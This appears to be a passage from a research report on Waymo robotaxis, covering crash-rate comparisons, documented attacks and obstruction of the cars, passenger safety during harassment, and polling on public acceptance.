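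The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported from company narratives, many of which lacked detail. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They also compared San Francisco's robotaxis with drivers across a wider area that includes Oakland. None of this is likely to explain a gap of 68%, and earlier studies using other methods also found lower crash rates. The result applies only to Waymo, because no other company publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

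### Making the cars more assertive

In 2025, Waymo said it had made its cars more assertive in San Francisco because a car that is too passive disrupts the traffic around it. An assertive car accepts smaller gaps, starts sooner at stop signs and holds its place when someone tries to squeeze in.

These changes carry different risks. Setting off promptly when others are waiting for the car, as Pelikan recommends, saves everybody time and could have spared the family at the curb a fright. Not making room for a driver who is cutting in is more dangerous, because it works only if that driver gives up. If he is counting on the robotaxi to brake and it brakes less readily than before, the two cars could collide.

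Driving more like a person can also mean breaking rules as people do. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but there was no driver to ticket. That fall, the school district in Austin complained that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, and in December the company recalled its software to fix the problem. It isn't clear that assertive tuning caused either violation, since a car can also pass a school bus because its software misread the scene. But the reason hardly matters to a parent, and complaints about cars blocking the street, sometimes in the way of emergency crews, can be replaced by complaints about cars failing to stop.

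The IIHS comparison can't show whether the change has made the cars less safe, because its data end in December 2024. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes through June 2026, with over four-fifths of the miles driven after 2024. That is almost the same as the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found for the earlier period. The two analyses use different methods, so a small decline in safety could go unnoticed, but a large one should be visible. Individual crashes can still change how people see the cars. In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major accidents, opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

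## Attacks, blockades and trapped passengers in police, court and press records

Crash data don't include drivers who cut in front of a robotaxi without touching it or pedestrians who stop one for fun. Someone who slashes its tires is more likely to appear in a police report, a court file or the news. These records give dates and damage, and occasionally the attacker's reasons, but they are a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

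### Arizona, 2017 to 2020

Waymo began testing its vans in Chandler, a city near Phoenix, in 2017. By January 2019, a Chandler detective had counted at least 21 attacks on them, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019). The vans usually had an employee at the wheel as a backup.

Around noon one day in October 2018, a man came out of a park, slashed a tire on a van waiting at an intersection and disappeared on foot, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Other people threw rocks or tried to run the vans off the road, and one threatened an employee with a piece of PVC pipe. That August, a 69-year-old man had waved a revolver at a van and its backup driver. He told police that he "despises" driverless cars and mentioned the pedestrian whom an Uber test car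 had killed in neighboring Tempe in March. He got a year of supervised probation, according to Stern's *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too*.

Police had several reports that a man in a Jeep had tried to run vans off the road, once by driving at one head-on, but he got only a warning. His wife said he "finds it entertaining to brake hard" in front of the vans, and that she may have forced some to pull over so she could yell at them. The couple said the trouble began when a van nearly hit their 10-year-old son, who was playing in a cul-de-sac.

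Another man, who was drunk, stood in the road in front of a van one evening because he was tired of seeing Waymo's vehicles in his neighborhood. The employee on board declined to file charges and told police the company preferred to stop sending vehicles to the area. He too got a warning.

In several cases, employees told Chandler police that Waymo preferred not to prosecute, and officers wrote that the company was often unwilling to hand over video. Waymo denied that it was trying to avoid bad publicity. It said it reported incidents it considered dangerous and had given police photos and videos.

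Stern found similar reports in Tempe. Two days after the fatal Uber crash, a Toyota driver tried to force a Waymo off the road. In July 2018, a man jumped out and made as if to throw a boulder through a passenger window. Another man followed Waymo vehicles in both cities, swerving around them and making faces at the people inside. A company representative told Chandler police that backup drivers were switching to manual control because they couldn't predict what he would do. This disrupted the tests even though he didn't damage anything.

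The attacks continued in 2020, when several people threw eggs at Waymo's vans and one man followed the vans all day in his car to hit more of them, according to The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021).

### San Francisco, 2024

At about 8:50 p.m. on February 10, 2024, San Francisco police found one of Waymo's driverless taxis burning in the 700 block of Jackson Street, in Chinatown. The car was empty and nobody was hurt, but the fire destroyed it. Vandals had set it alight with a firework, according to Local News Matters' *San Francisco police identify teen suspected in Waymo autonomous vehicle arson case* (2024). Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* describes onlookers cheering.

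Investigators identified a 14-year-old boy as the suspect and searched his home on March 27, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update* (2024). Prosecutors charged him and left juvenile probation officers to decide whether he should be arrested. Police had said 10 to 15 people surrounded the car, but as of mid-April Local News Matters knew of no other arrests. The boy's case offers little evidence of why the others joined in.

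That June, someone slashed the tires of 20 Waymo cars in three days. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists 17 times and places, all within 31 hours. Police traced the attacks to an overdue rental car and found Ronaile Burton, 36, inside it. Burton then allegedly slashed the tires and broke windows of both the rental car and the tow truck that had come for it, and vandalized five ordinary vehicles with people in them.

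Police arrested Burton on June 26, and a court released her two days later without requiring bail. Police arrested her again on July 3 after linking her to the other 17 slashings. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office (2024) charged her with 17 counts of vandalism, each causing more than $400 in damage, in addition to a case over a three-car convoy of Waymos. She pleaded not guilty on July 10, and a judge ordered her held without bail. The cars' cameras had recorded every incident, which made the evidence unusually good for a tire-slashing case.

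Waymo also sued her, asking for about $22,000 in compensation for 19 cars and $66,000 in punitive damages, according to The Independent. In a second lawsuit, it accused a Tesla owner of deliberately ramming a Waymo from behind and threatening the employee who came to deal with it. The two lawsuits sought about $271,000 in total. They were a change for Waymo, which had often declined to help prosecutors in Arizona.

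### Los Angeles and San Francisco, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, protests against federal immigration raids in Los Angeles turned violent, and people smashed and burned Waymo cars downtown. The company counted at least six damaged cars (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). Analysts estimate that each one costs $150,000 to $200,000, so the loss could have reached about $1 million if all six were beyond repair. Waymo said passengers had got out before the vandalism began. Police warned people to stay away because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride.

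The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office announced charges, including vandalism, against more than a dozen people on June 11 (*District Attorney Hochman Announces Charges Tied to Immigration Protests*, 2025). By June 17 the number had reached 30 (*District Attorney Hochman Announces Additional Charges Filed in Connection to Immigration Protests*, 2025). These totals cover the protests as a whole, including assaults on police and looting, so they don't give the number of people charged over the cars.

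A month later, Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, immobilized far more cars in San Francisco without touching any. He got 50 people to go to a long dead-end street at dusk and order a Waymo at the same moment, and nobody got in. Walz called it a "DDOS", or distributed denial of service, an attack in which many computers flood a website with requests. He made the prank public in October, and *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDOS attack* (SFist, 2025) reports that each participant paid a $5 no-show fee. Waymo shut down service in the immediate area, according to *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), and did not restore rides until the next morning.

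Prosecutors charged Walker Reed Quinn, 45, with attacking four Waymo cars in San Francisco's South of Market district between July 4 and August 11, 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025), he dived onto the hood of one car and put a traffic cone over its sensors. On the morning of July 29, he damaged the tires and a mirror of a second car and, less than half an hour later, a sensor and a windshield wiper of a third. On August 11, he allegedly yelled incoherently at a car with a passenger inside and stomped on the windshield until it caved in.

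Three of the counts were for damage above $400, and one was for a smaller amount after earlier vandalism convictions. The complaint also alleges that at the time, Quinn was out of custody awaiting trial in other felony cases, one of which involved damage to a Waymo. Prosecutors asked the court to detain him.

In the early afternoon of July 11, 2026, a bystander filmed a man attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood. Police arrested the man, who faced possible vandalism charges, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

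### Denver, 2026

Since September, a man in Denver has been trapping Waymo cars and then throwing eggs at them. He stops his silver Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo car and surrounds the Waymo with traffic cones from his trunk so that it can't leave. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) reports that Waymo counted at least 30 episodes. The company had to take the cars off the road for cleaning, which cost about $2,000.

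The Denver District Attorney's Office said no crime appeared to have occurred because the eggs had caused no damage, and it treated the matter as civil. Stumpf reports that Waymo disagrees and counts the cleaning and the time out of service as damage. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that prosecutors have kept collecting evidence of possible damage and plan to work with the City Attorney's Office on a legal way to stop the man.

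The San Francisco vandalism counts against Burton and Quinn are based on damage to the cars. The Denver man has obstructed more cars than Quinn did, but vandalism law doesn't suit his conduct well because the cars usually need only a wash afterward. A law against interfering with the cars would not require damage.

### Passengers who can't drive away

Most of these incidents cost the company money, but the same acts are more serious when a passenger is on board. Slashdot's *Some Passengers Riding in Waymo's Driverless Cars Face Uncomfortable Situations* summarizes interviews with four Waymo passengers, three of them women, that the Washington Post published in December 2024.

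Stephanie, a tech worker, was riding with her sister at 10:30 on a Saturday night when several young men in another car came close, honking and shouting that the women were "hot". Stephanie didn't know how to change her car's route, and she was afraid of leading the men to her home. She called 911, but the dispatcher said that police couldn't send a patrol car to a moving vehicle. The men gave up when she was about a minute from home.

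A man walked in front of Amina's robotaxi, which stopped in the middle of the street, and he flirted with her. Elliot's robotaxi was waiting at a red light late at night when a man tried to get in, knocked on the window and briefly showed what looked like a knife. Elliot wished that someone could have "slammed on the gas".

Madelline's robotaxi stopped at around 2 a.m. because two drivers ahead were fighting and had blocked an intersection. Nobody was harassing her or the car, but she couldn't turn off the street as a human driver might have. She still prefers Waymo to Uber and Lyft, because their drivers sometimes make her uncomfortable. Passengers in a driverless car avoid one source of harassment but lose a person who could help with others. Four interviews are too few to tell which effect is larger, particularly since the Post sought people who had been frightened.

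*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports a more violent case from May 2026, in which two vandals attacked a car carrying Sherman Watson late at night in San Francisco's Marina district. Watson was in the front passenger seat when the windshield shattered, and he thought his life was in danger. For about 10 minutes, he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car.

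Some earlier attacks also involved cars with people on board. Waymo said some of the cars in the 2024 tire slashings had passengers in them. A few years ago, a man with a hatchet chased several robotaxis belonging to Cruise, then a Waymo rival in San Francisco, and Mathews notes that some were carrying riders.

### Whether a robotaxi should be able to escape

These accounts are a strong argument for some kind of escape mode that would let a passenger or the company order the car away from a threat, even if that means departing from its normal driving. Human drivers get away from threats without much thought. In June 2018, a Waymo backup driver in Tempe noticed a man following her and brandishing a pipe, so she drove to a police substation. When the man with the boulder stopped another van that July, its driver took over and pulled into a restaurant parking lot. Stephanie was in much the same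 position as the first driver, but she could not steer the car.

An escape mode might also deter people from blocking robotaxis. Anyone who blocks one today can be nearly certain that it won't move. By the logic of Millard-Ball's crossing game, even a small chance that it would pull away could make people less willing to stand in front of it.

The chance that the car will drive through people has to be real, and a car that does so when a passenger is frightened will sooner or later injure someone, possibly someone who is not an attacker. The British law commissions noted that software may not be able to tell a hostile crowd from one around a casualty. A drunk passenger could also trigger the escape mode as a joke. A court might treat the rule as premeditation, as it might with a car programmed to press on.

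One reader who commented on Slashdot's summary wanted an emergency button and support agents who could hand the car to a remote driver. Another replied that a remote driver, with a delayed signal and a restricted view, would probably run someone over, and suggested a loudspeaker to tell people that the car was filming them.

The five passengers needed different things, and most did not need the car to threaten anyone. Stephanie needed a simple way to redirect the car from her home to somewhere else, such as a police station. Madelline needed it to turn around. Elliot needed it to run a red light, which is illegal but could be safe if the cross street was empty. Amina and Watson each had someone standing at the car, so reversing would have been the safest escape, but only if nobody was behind it.

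A limited escape mode could therefore let the car reroute, reverse, make a U-turn or cross an empty intersection, while still blocking any path that would hit a person. It would also let the passenger use the horn, which Watson couldn't do. It would not free a car surrounded by people. That is the most frightening case and the one where the argument for driving at people is strongest, but it also carries the highest risk of killing someone.

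### What the companies do

Waymo's support agents stay on the line with passengers who call about harassment, and the company says it works with police where appropriate. The agents can't choose the route, but a passenger can change the destination or tell the car to pull over, in the app or through an agent. Part of Stephanie's problem was that she didn't know this, and better instructions could fix that more easily than new software could. A new destination wouldn't have helped Watson if the car wouldn't move.

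Camera footage can identify attackers, but the company decides who gets it. The cars' video was central to the case against Burton. Stephanie, who had not caught the other car's license plate, asked Waymo for the video and did not get it. Watson, whose car's windshield was broken in an attack while he was inside, also asked, and Waymo refused because it saw no proper legal justification for his request. Police had classified the attack as "malicious mischief", and according to Barmann they couldn't seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

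Privacy is a reasonable argument for not releasing footage freely, because robotaxis film everybody they pass. Critics in Los Angeles complained of a mobile surveillance platform after police used a Waymo's video in a 2025 hit-and-run investigation. In an interview with Michigan Public (2026), Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, warned that companies could use a legal duty to protect people as a pretext for collecting identifiable data without limit. But a passenger's request for video of an attack on her own ride is much narrower, and a company could meet it by sending the video to police whenever a passenger files a report.

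Waymo also withdraws its cars when trouble seems likely. It stopped serving downtown Los Angeles on June 9, 2025, but continued elsewhere in the region. In San Francisco, where vandals had spray-painted a car in the Financial District, it kept operating but paused service in areas where it expected protests, according to CBT News. It had also withdrawn cars locally after Walz's prank and when the drunk man stood in the road in Chandler.

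Withdrawing service protects passengers and cars, and losing an evening of service is a minor harm during a riot. It is harder to justify in a quieter neighborhood, because it shows people that blocking the cars works and leaves residents who want to ride without service. Nobody has measured whether obstruction increased after Waymo gave way in Chandler.

### Documented and inferred motives

Reporters and experts have offered many explanations for these attacks, but few attackers have explained themselves. The table separates motives based on what the people involved said from those suggested by others.

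| Motive | Main cases | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the cars, anger at testing | Chandler revolver, Jeep and roadblock cases | Documented: their own words to police or reporters |
| Amusement | Jeep driver in Chandler, Walz's prank | Documented: his wife's account, Walz's own posts |
| Unrelated protest | Los Angeles, June 2025 | Protest documented, reason for choosing the cars inferred |
| Livelihood | Denver | Inferred from the man's car |
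| Anger at technology firms | Chinatown fire | Inferred by commentators |
| Mental illness | Burton, Quinn | Inferred from a lawyer's statement and press descriptions |
| Theft | None | No evidence in these cases |

The evidence for a livelihood motive is weak. In Denver, the man's Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, and Lyft competes with Waymo. Tangermann infers that he may resent the robotaxis as a rival, but calls his motives "hazy". He may drive for Lyft, but people can lease such a car for other reasons, and driving for Lyft would not by itself explain the egging. Chandler officials heard complaints about job losses, but the attackers there who gave reasons cited safety and the cars' presence in their neighborhood, not work.

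In Los Angeles, the slogans on the burned cars were about immigration raids, according to TIME (2025), but that doesn't explain why people burned robotaxis. People may have seen the cars as symbols of big technology companies or as mobile police cameras. The cars may also simply have been the easiest targets, since they were parked in a row with no owner nearby. Mathews notes that it wasn't clear whether anyone had singled out the robotaxis, and people also destroyed electric rental scooters.

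The evidence of mental illness is weaker than the coverage suggests. Burton's public defender called her "someone in need of help and not jail", but that is a lawyer's plea for a client and could refer to poverty or addiction. SFist's *Guy seen climbing atop Waymo and vandalizing it charged in four separate* (2025) calls Quinn "unhinged", and prosecutors say he yelled incoherently, but neither is a diagnosis. The charges against Burton and Quinn are all for vandalism, although the cost of the sensors would make theft a plausible motive.

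A single person can also have more than one motive. The Jeep driver in Chandler was afraid for his son and also enjoyed braking in front of the vans, so he was both a resister and a griefer by the definitions used here. It would be hard to say which motive led him to go out on any particular day.

### Testing two explanations

Ryan Calo, a law professor and co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, thinks the cars attract violence because they are robots with nothing human about them. In the lab's *Waymos' lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025), he says they are "more thrilling to vandalize than a mailbox" and doubts that people would do the same to something that felt more like a person. The Chinese drivers who said they would treat a robot with feelings more gently fit this idea, as do the online players who felt less guilt about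 exploiting a machine.

Some of the incidents don't fit Calo's explanation well. In Chandler, attackers threatened people who were visible inside the vans with a pipe and a gun. Burton is accused of attacking robotaxis and then five ordinary vehicles with people inside. The explanation might still hold for many other attackers, and researchers could test it with company records. Waymo's cars in California have no passenger for nearly half their miles. If attackers avoid harming people, well over half the attacks should fall on empty cars, after allowing for the time of day and how well people can see inside. Waymo could also fit a random part of its fleet with human-like displays, such as those in the British hidden-driver study, and compare attacks on the two groups of cars.

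Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist at the City University of New York, emphasizes who owns the cars. In the Chandler report, he compared the cars to scabs, workers who replace strikers, and said that people were "lashing out justifiably". *When driverless cars are attacked, who's the target?* (Levin, 2024) quotes him after the Chinatown fire describing the cars as "the vulnerable extension of the tech bro billionaires".

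People might attack driverless cars as scabs that replace human drivers or as stand-ins for billionaires, and these motives should produce different patterns. If attackers see the cars as scabs, taxi and delivery drivers should be overrepresented among the attackers police identify. If they see the cars as stand-ins for billionaires, a Tesla or Waymo robotaxi should be attacked more often per mile than an obscure company's car on the same streets, and attacks should rise after news that makes the owner unpopular. Incident counts can't settle the moral question of whether the attacks are justified.

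Phil Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Levin a simpler explanation. He thinks people are frustrated because the cars block traffic and get in the way of emergency crews, though he sees no excuse for vandalism. If he is right, attacks should cluster on the streets where robotaxis stall and in the weeks after they do. His explanation is probably the easiest to check, because cities already collect complaints about blocked streets. It would also give companies the clearest remedy.

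### Why no rate can be trusted

The records allow a crude estimate of how often attacks happen in one place. In Chandler, police knew of at least 21 attacks in about two years. Waymo said in late 2018 that its vans were driving more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. If they had done so for all 730 days, they would have covered 18.25 million miles, and

21 ÷ 18.25 = 1.15 attacks per million miles

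or one attack for about every 870,000 miles.

Almost every part of this calculation is doubtful. It uses miles for all of Arizona but counts attacks only in Chandler. Waymo had only just started in 2017 and probably drove much less at first. If its average mileage was half the later figure, the rate doubles to 2.3 per million miles. Waymo told KTAR News that only a handful of incidents had merited a report to police. If a handful means five, the rate of those incidents is 0.27 per million miles.

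Many acts never reach the police. Waymo counted 30 episodes in Denver, but its investigator reported only seven to the police. If Chandler police also heard of only seven in every 30, the true number there would be 90, and if the mileage were also halved, the rate would be nearly 10 per million miles. The plausible estimates differ by a factor of more than 30. The share reported in Denver may not apply to Chandler, but no better figure is available. Even Waymo's count omits people who step out to make a car brake and then walk on, unless someone at the company reviews the video and decides they did it deliberately.

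A few people can also account for most of a city's total. The incidents in this section include 29 acts of damage to Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. Prosecutors or police attribute 20 of them to Burton and five to Quinn, counting his earlier case. Waymo reports 82 million driverless miles for the Bay Area through June 2026, which gives a rate of about 0.35 acts per million miles, or 0.05 without those two people. Because one person can cause an increase like this within a week, and an arrest can end it, the increase is not good evidence that the city's attitude toward the cars has changed.

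Those 29 also include only the acts that became news. Reporters prefer fires, crowds and good video, and a dented door gets no coverage. A tally by publication date can also misplace an event or count it twice. The attack on Watson's car took place in May 2026 but reached the press in July, when he told a newspaper about it. Walz's prank took place in July 2025 and made headlines that October, then again in August 2026, when *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (Hong, 2026) used it to illustrate the security risks of robotaxis.

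Miles may also be the wrong denominator for attack rates. A car is easiest to attack when it is standing still, so an hour in a crowded nightlife district probably exposes it to more risk of attack than 60 miles on a freeway. As Waymo moves into suburbs and onto faster roads, its attacks per mile could fall even if people remain just as hostile.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with ordinary cars. People slash tires and break windows on ordinary cars too, and Burton allegedly did both. To show that robotaxis attract special hostility, a researcher would need the number of attacks on, say, human-driven taxis in the same districts at the same hours. Police could supply some of this data, but damage to the two kinds of car is discovered differently. A robotaxi films the person who slashes its tire, while the owner of a parked sedan may find a flat in the morning and assume a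 nail caused it. Teoh and colleagues could compare Waymo's crashes with human drivers' because federal rules made companies report every contact, but no similar rule covers vandalism.

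## What opinion polls show and whether familiarity changes minds

Most people surveyed about driverless cars have never been inside one. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults whether they "ever ride in a driverless car", and only 5% said yes (Bishop, 2026).

Other polls found different shares of people who had ridden in a driverless car. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports 4% of 1,112 citizens surveyed in May. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports 7% of 8,567 adults in the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, conducted in February and March. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) reports 10% in a Gallup poll from October 2025.

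Growth in ridership can't explain the spread, because Gallup's figure is the highest and the oldest. Wording may explain some of it. "Do you ever ride" can sound like a question about habits, so someone who took one robotaxi on vacation might say no. Other people may count a ride in a Tesla that steered itself while its owner watched the road. In April 2026, only 58% of 2,898 vehicle owners correctly identified full automation, according to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026).

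### Riding, owning, allowing and regulating

Most pollsters ask people about riding in self-driving cars. AAA, the American motoring association, asks drivers whether doing so would frighten them. The share who said yes rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, Automotive Fleet (2023) reported. It was 66% in 2024 and 61% in January 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The share who would trust such a car rose from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, according to AAA.

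Pollsters who ask about something other than fear get quite different results.

| Question | Pollster and date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How comfortable would you be riding in one? | Pew, February 2026 | 23% at least somewhat comfortable, 71% not |
| Would you want to ride in one? | YouGov, May 2026 | 32% would, 55% would not, 4% already had |
| Which taxi would you choose at the same price and convenience? | YouGov, August 2025 | 9% driverless, 78% human driver |
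| Would you own or lease one? | Gallup, October 2025 | 19% would |
| Should driverless taxis operate in your city or town? | YouGov, May 2026 | 31% support, 51% oppose |
| Should driverless cars be more or less regulated? | YouGov, May 2026 | 71% more, 6% less |

A person may want to try a robotaxi once out of curiosity and still prefer a human driver for the trip to the airport. That would explain much of the gap between the 32% who would want a ride and the 9% who would pick the driverless taxi, all else being equal. Trust also depends on the trip. JD Power found that 54% of vehicle owners had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% to carry children.

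Whether people want to own a driverless car depends on cost and how much they enjoy driving, as well as trust. In Gallup's poll, 73% said they would rather own a car that they drive themselves. Many of them might still take a robotaxi home from a bar, so the 19% figure for people who would buy or lease a driverless car is a poor guide to demand for rides.

People's views on whether to allow driverless taxis mostly match their willingness to ride in one. In Pew's 2021 survey, 86% of those who thought driverless cars were a good idea for society wanted to ride in one, and 89% of those who thought them a bad idea did not. The two opinions can differ because allowing the taxis also affects other people's choices and the streets everyone uses. Someone who would never ride in one may see no reason to ban them, while a keen passenger may worry about traffic or taxi drivers' jobs.

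People can want more regulation whether or not they like the cars. In YouGov's May survey, at least 20% of respondents wanted stricter rules without opposing driverless taxis, even if every opponent wanted stricter rules too. YouGov's question didn't mention a specific rule, and many respondents probably didn't know the current ones. In September 2023, YouGov had asked 1,500 citizens about specific rules, and 85% supported special safety tests, 83% special markings on the cars, and 79% a human backup driver. Requiring a backup driver would end driverless service, and requiring markings would rule out the unmarked cars that some researchers and carmakers have proposed as protection from bullying.

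Riding in driverless cars doesn't seem to weaken support for community input. Three-quarters of the people in the Transportation Heartbeat survey said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and riders were as likely to say so as everyone else. A company that wins people over as passengers therefore can't count on them to oppose local rules.

### Cities with and without service

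People who live where robotaxis operate are more accepting of them. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research project, surveyed more than 3,000 Americans, and Kothari reported the results in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* in January 2026. In areas that Waymo serves, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in Waymo's areas would let their children ride in one, versus 12% elsewhere.

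Part of this 18-point gap may have existed before the first robotaxi arrived, because companies don't pick cities at random. Waymo started in big cities, where residents are keener to begin with. In July 2025, Marist Poll found that 31% of big-city residents would be very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 14% of suburban residents and 3% of people in small towns.

New York offers a rough check because it is the country's biggest city and had no robotaxi service. City & State's *New Yorkers not that interested in hailing a robotaxi* reports that the same research project polled 500 New Yorkers that January, and 34% said self-driving taxis should be legal, while 45% said they should be illegal. The 34% matches the figure for places without Waymo, so living in a big city doesn't seem to be enough to produce the higher support. However, New York's unusually large and well-organized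 taxi trade may pull its figure down.

London was in a similar position in June 2026, still waiting for a planned commercial robotaxi service. GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a YouGov poll for the Greater London Authority, asked 1,053 residents whether "in principle" they supported or opposed autonomous passenger vehicles in the city. It found that 29% supported them, 42% opposed them and 23% chose "neither". YouGov's American question doesn't offer that last option, so the two polls aren't directly comparable. Londoners worried most about how the cars would cope with the unexpected (48%).

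Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US), a campaign group that wants tighter rules, polled three Texas cities for a report that FOX 4's *Texans support autonomous vehicles* (2026) summarized that June. In Austin, where Waymo has operated longest, 36% considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. But Austin was also the most opposed to Tesla's service, and 73% said Tesla should not run its Robotaxi there until it could show that it was safe. Although SAVE-US may have chosen questions that encouraged this answer, it asked the same questions in all three cities. The pattern suggests that people with robotaxis on their streets judge each company separately instead of becoming fonder of all of them.

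### San Francisco's change of mind

San Francisco has the clearest record of opinion changing. GrowSF, an advocacy group that favors the cars, asked voters whether they supported "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29% and strong opposition from 35% to 16%. The polling firm FM3 interviewed 802 voters by phone and online for the July 2025 poll.

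In the San Francisco Chronicle's 2026 poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings, according to the paper's article as Mass Transit reprinted it. In GrowSF's 2025 poll, which had no "mixed" option, 38% strongly supported the cars, 16% strongly opposed them, and 42% were only somewhat for or against them. If the people who were only somewhat for or against roughly correspond to those with mixed feelings, the two polls agree within a few points, although the Chronicle's looks much less enthusiastic.

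Acceptance is far less settled in Los Angeles. The University of Southern California's Schaeffer Institute surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026, less than a year after people burned Waymo cars downtown. *What Angelenos Think About Driverless Cars* reports that only 5% had used a service like Waymo in the past year. Just 9% rated driverless cars safe from accidents, the lowest score of any form of transportation, though the 12% who rated Uber and Lyft safe was not significantly higher. On safety from harassment or crime, 23% rated driverless rides safe, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft, and the difference came almost entirely from women.

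Attacks on driverless cars in San Francisco continued while public opinion of the cars improved. Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%, but 16% of the city's roughly half a million registered voters is still about 80,000 people. The fall makes little difference to the number of attacks if hardly any opponents ever attack a car, and prosecutors attribute most of the recorded damage in the Bay Area to two people. Larger fleets also provide more targets, and people who stop a car for fun may have nothing against it.

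Liking the cars could even encourage some kinds of interference. About one in five people in the Transportation Heartbeat survey said they would step out in front of a driverless car more readily than in front of one with a driver, and people who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely to say so. Millard-Ball's argument predicts this of people who have learned that the car stops. However, the survey, like those of drivers' bullying intentions, recorded only what people said they would do.

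### Five explanations for the rise

GrowSF credits familiarity first for San Francisco's 22-point fall in opposition. Nationally, opposition to local driverless taxis barely changed, from 56% in a September 2023 YouGov poll to 58% in September 2025 (YouGov, *Driverless Cars*, 2025). The cause in San Francisco was therefore probably local, which fits GrowSF's explanation. The best evidence that seeing the cars matters comes from J.D. Power (2024), which found that, among people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, those in cities with robotaxis had more confidence in the technology (34%) than the general population (20%).

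Other polls are evidence against a simple link between familiarity and acceptance. Learning about driverless cars from a distance evidently does not have the same effect on opinion as living with them. JD Power's confidence index was 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026, although the share of vehicle owners who understood what full automation means had risen by 15 points. Gallup found that 58% of Americans thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers, up from 47% in 2018.

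Familiarity also explains little of the recent national improvement. Between September 2025 and May 2026, support for local driverless taxis in YouGov's polls rose from 24% to 31%, slightly more than the margin of error. Over the same period, the share of people who said their town had such taxis rose from 12% to 19%. If local service raises support by 18 points, as a generous reading of the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report implies, that 7-point increase in service would account for only about 1.3 points of the rise in support (0.07 × 18).

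**Better performance.** GrowSF asked 539 supporters for their reasons. Thirty percent said the cars were safer than human drivers, 16% that they were safer than ride-shares and 18% that the service was dependable or efficient. But people often find reasons for an opinion after they have formed it, and GrowSF didn't ask supporters whether they had changed their minds. The mix of cars had also changed. In 2023 San Franciscans shared the streets with both Cruise and Waymo, and Cruise has since closed its robotaxi business. A power outage in December 2025 left hundreds of Waymos stuck at intersections, but the Chronicle's later poll shows no sign of lasting damage to public opinion.

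**Self-selected riders.** Riders are much more positive than other people. In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, 72% of riders would feel comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, compared with 21% of non-riders. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders and 5% of others were extremely or very comfortable. But people who like new technology are the first to try it, so riders may have been more positive to begin with. Batur and Pendyala report that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree, and that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had, compared with 1.1% of those over 64. Repeat riders are also self-selected, because satisfied customers are more likely to return. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about autonomous taxis in full service, about 66% agreed that the taxis were safe, but only 36% would keep using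 them often if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary taxis.

Rides probably account for a good part of the 23-point rise in support in San Francisco, but some people who had never ridden must have changed their minds too. If the ride itself caused the whole 51-point gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, and support for the service moves as much as comfort does, then 45% of the city's voters (23 ÷ 51) would have had to take their first ride between the two polls for riding alone to produce that rise. The share would have to be even higher because some of the gap surely comes from who chooses to ride.

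Population turnover could have raised support in San Francisco, which has many newcomers, some of whom work in technology. If one voter in ten had been replaced, this would have raised support by at most 10 points, and only if everyone who left was an opponent and every newcomer a supporter. If 40% of those who left and 80% of newcomers were supporters, the gain would be 4 points.

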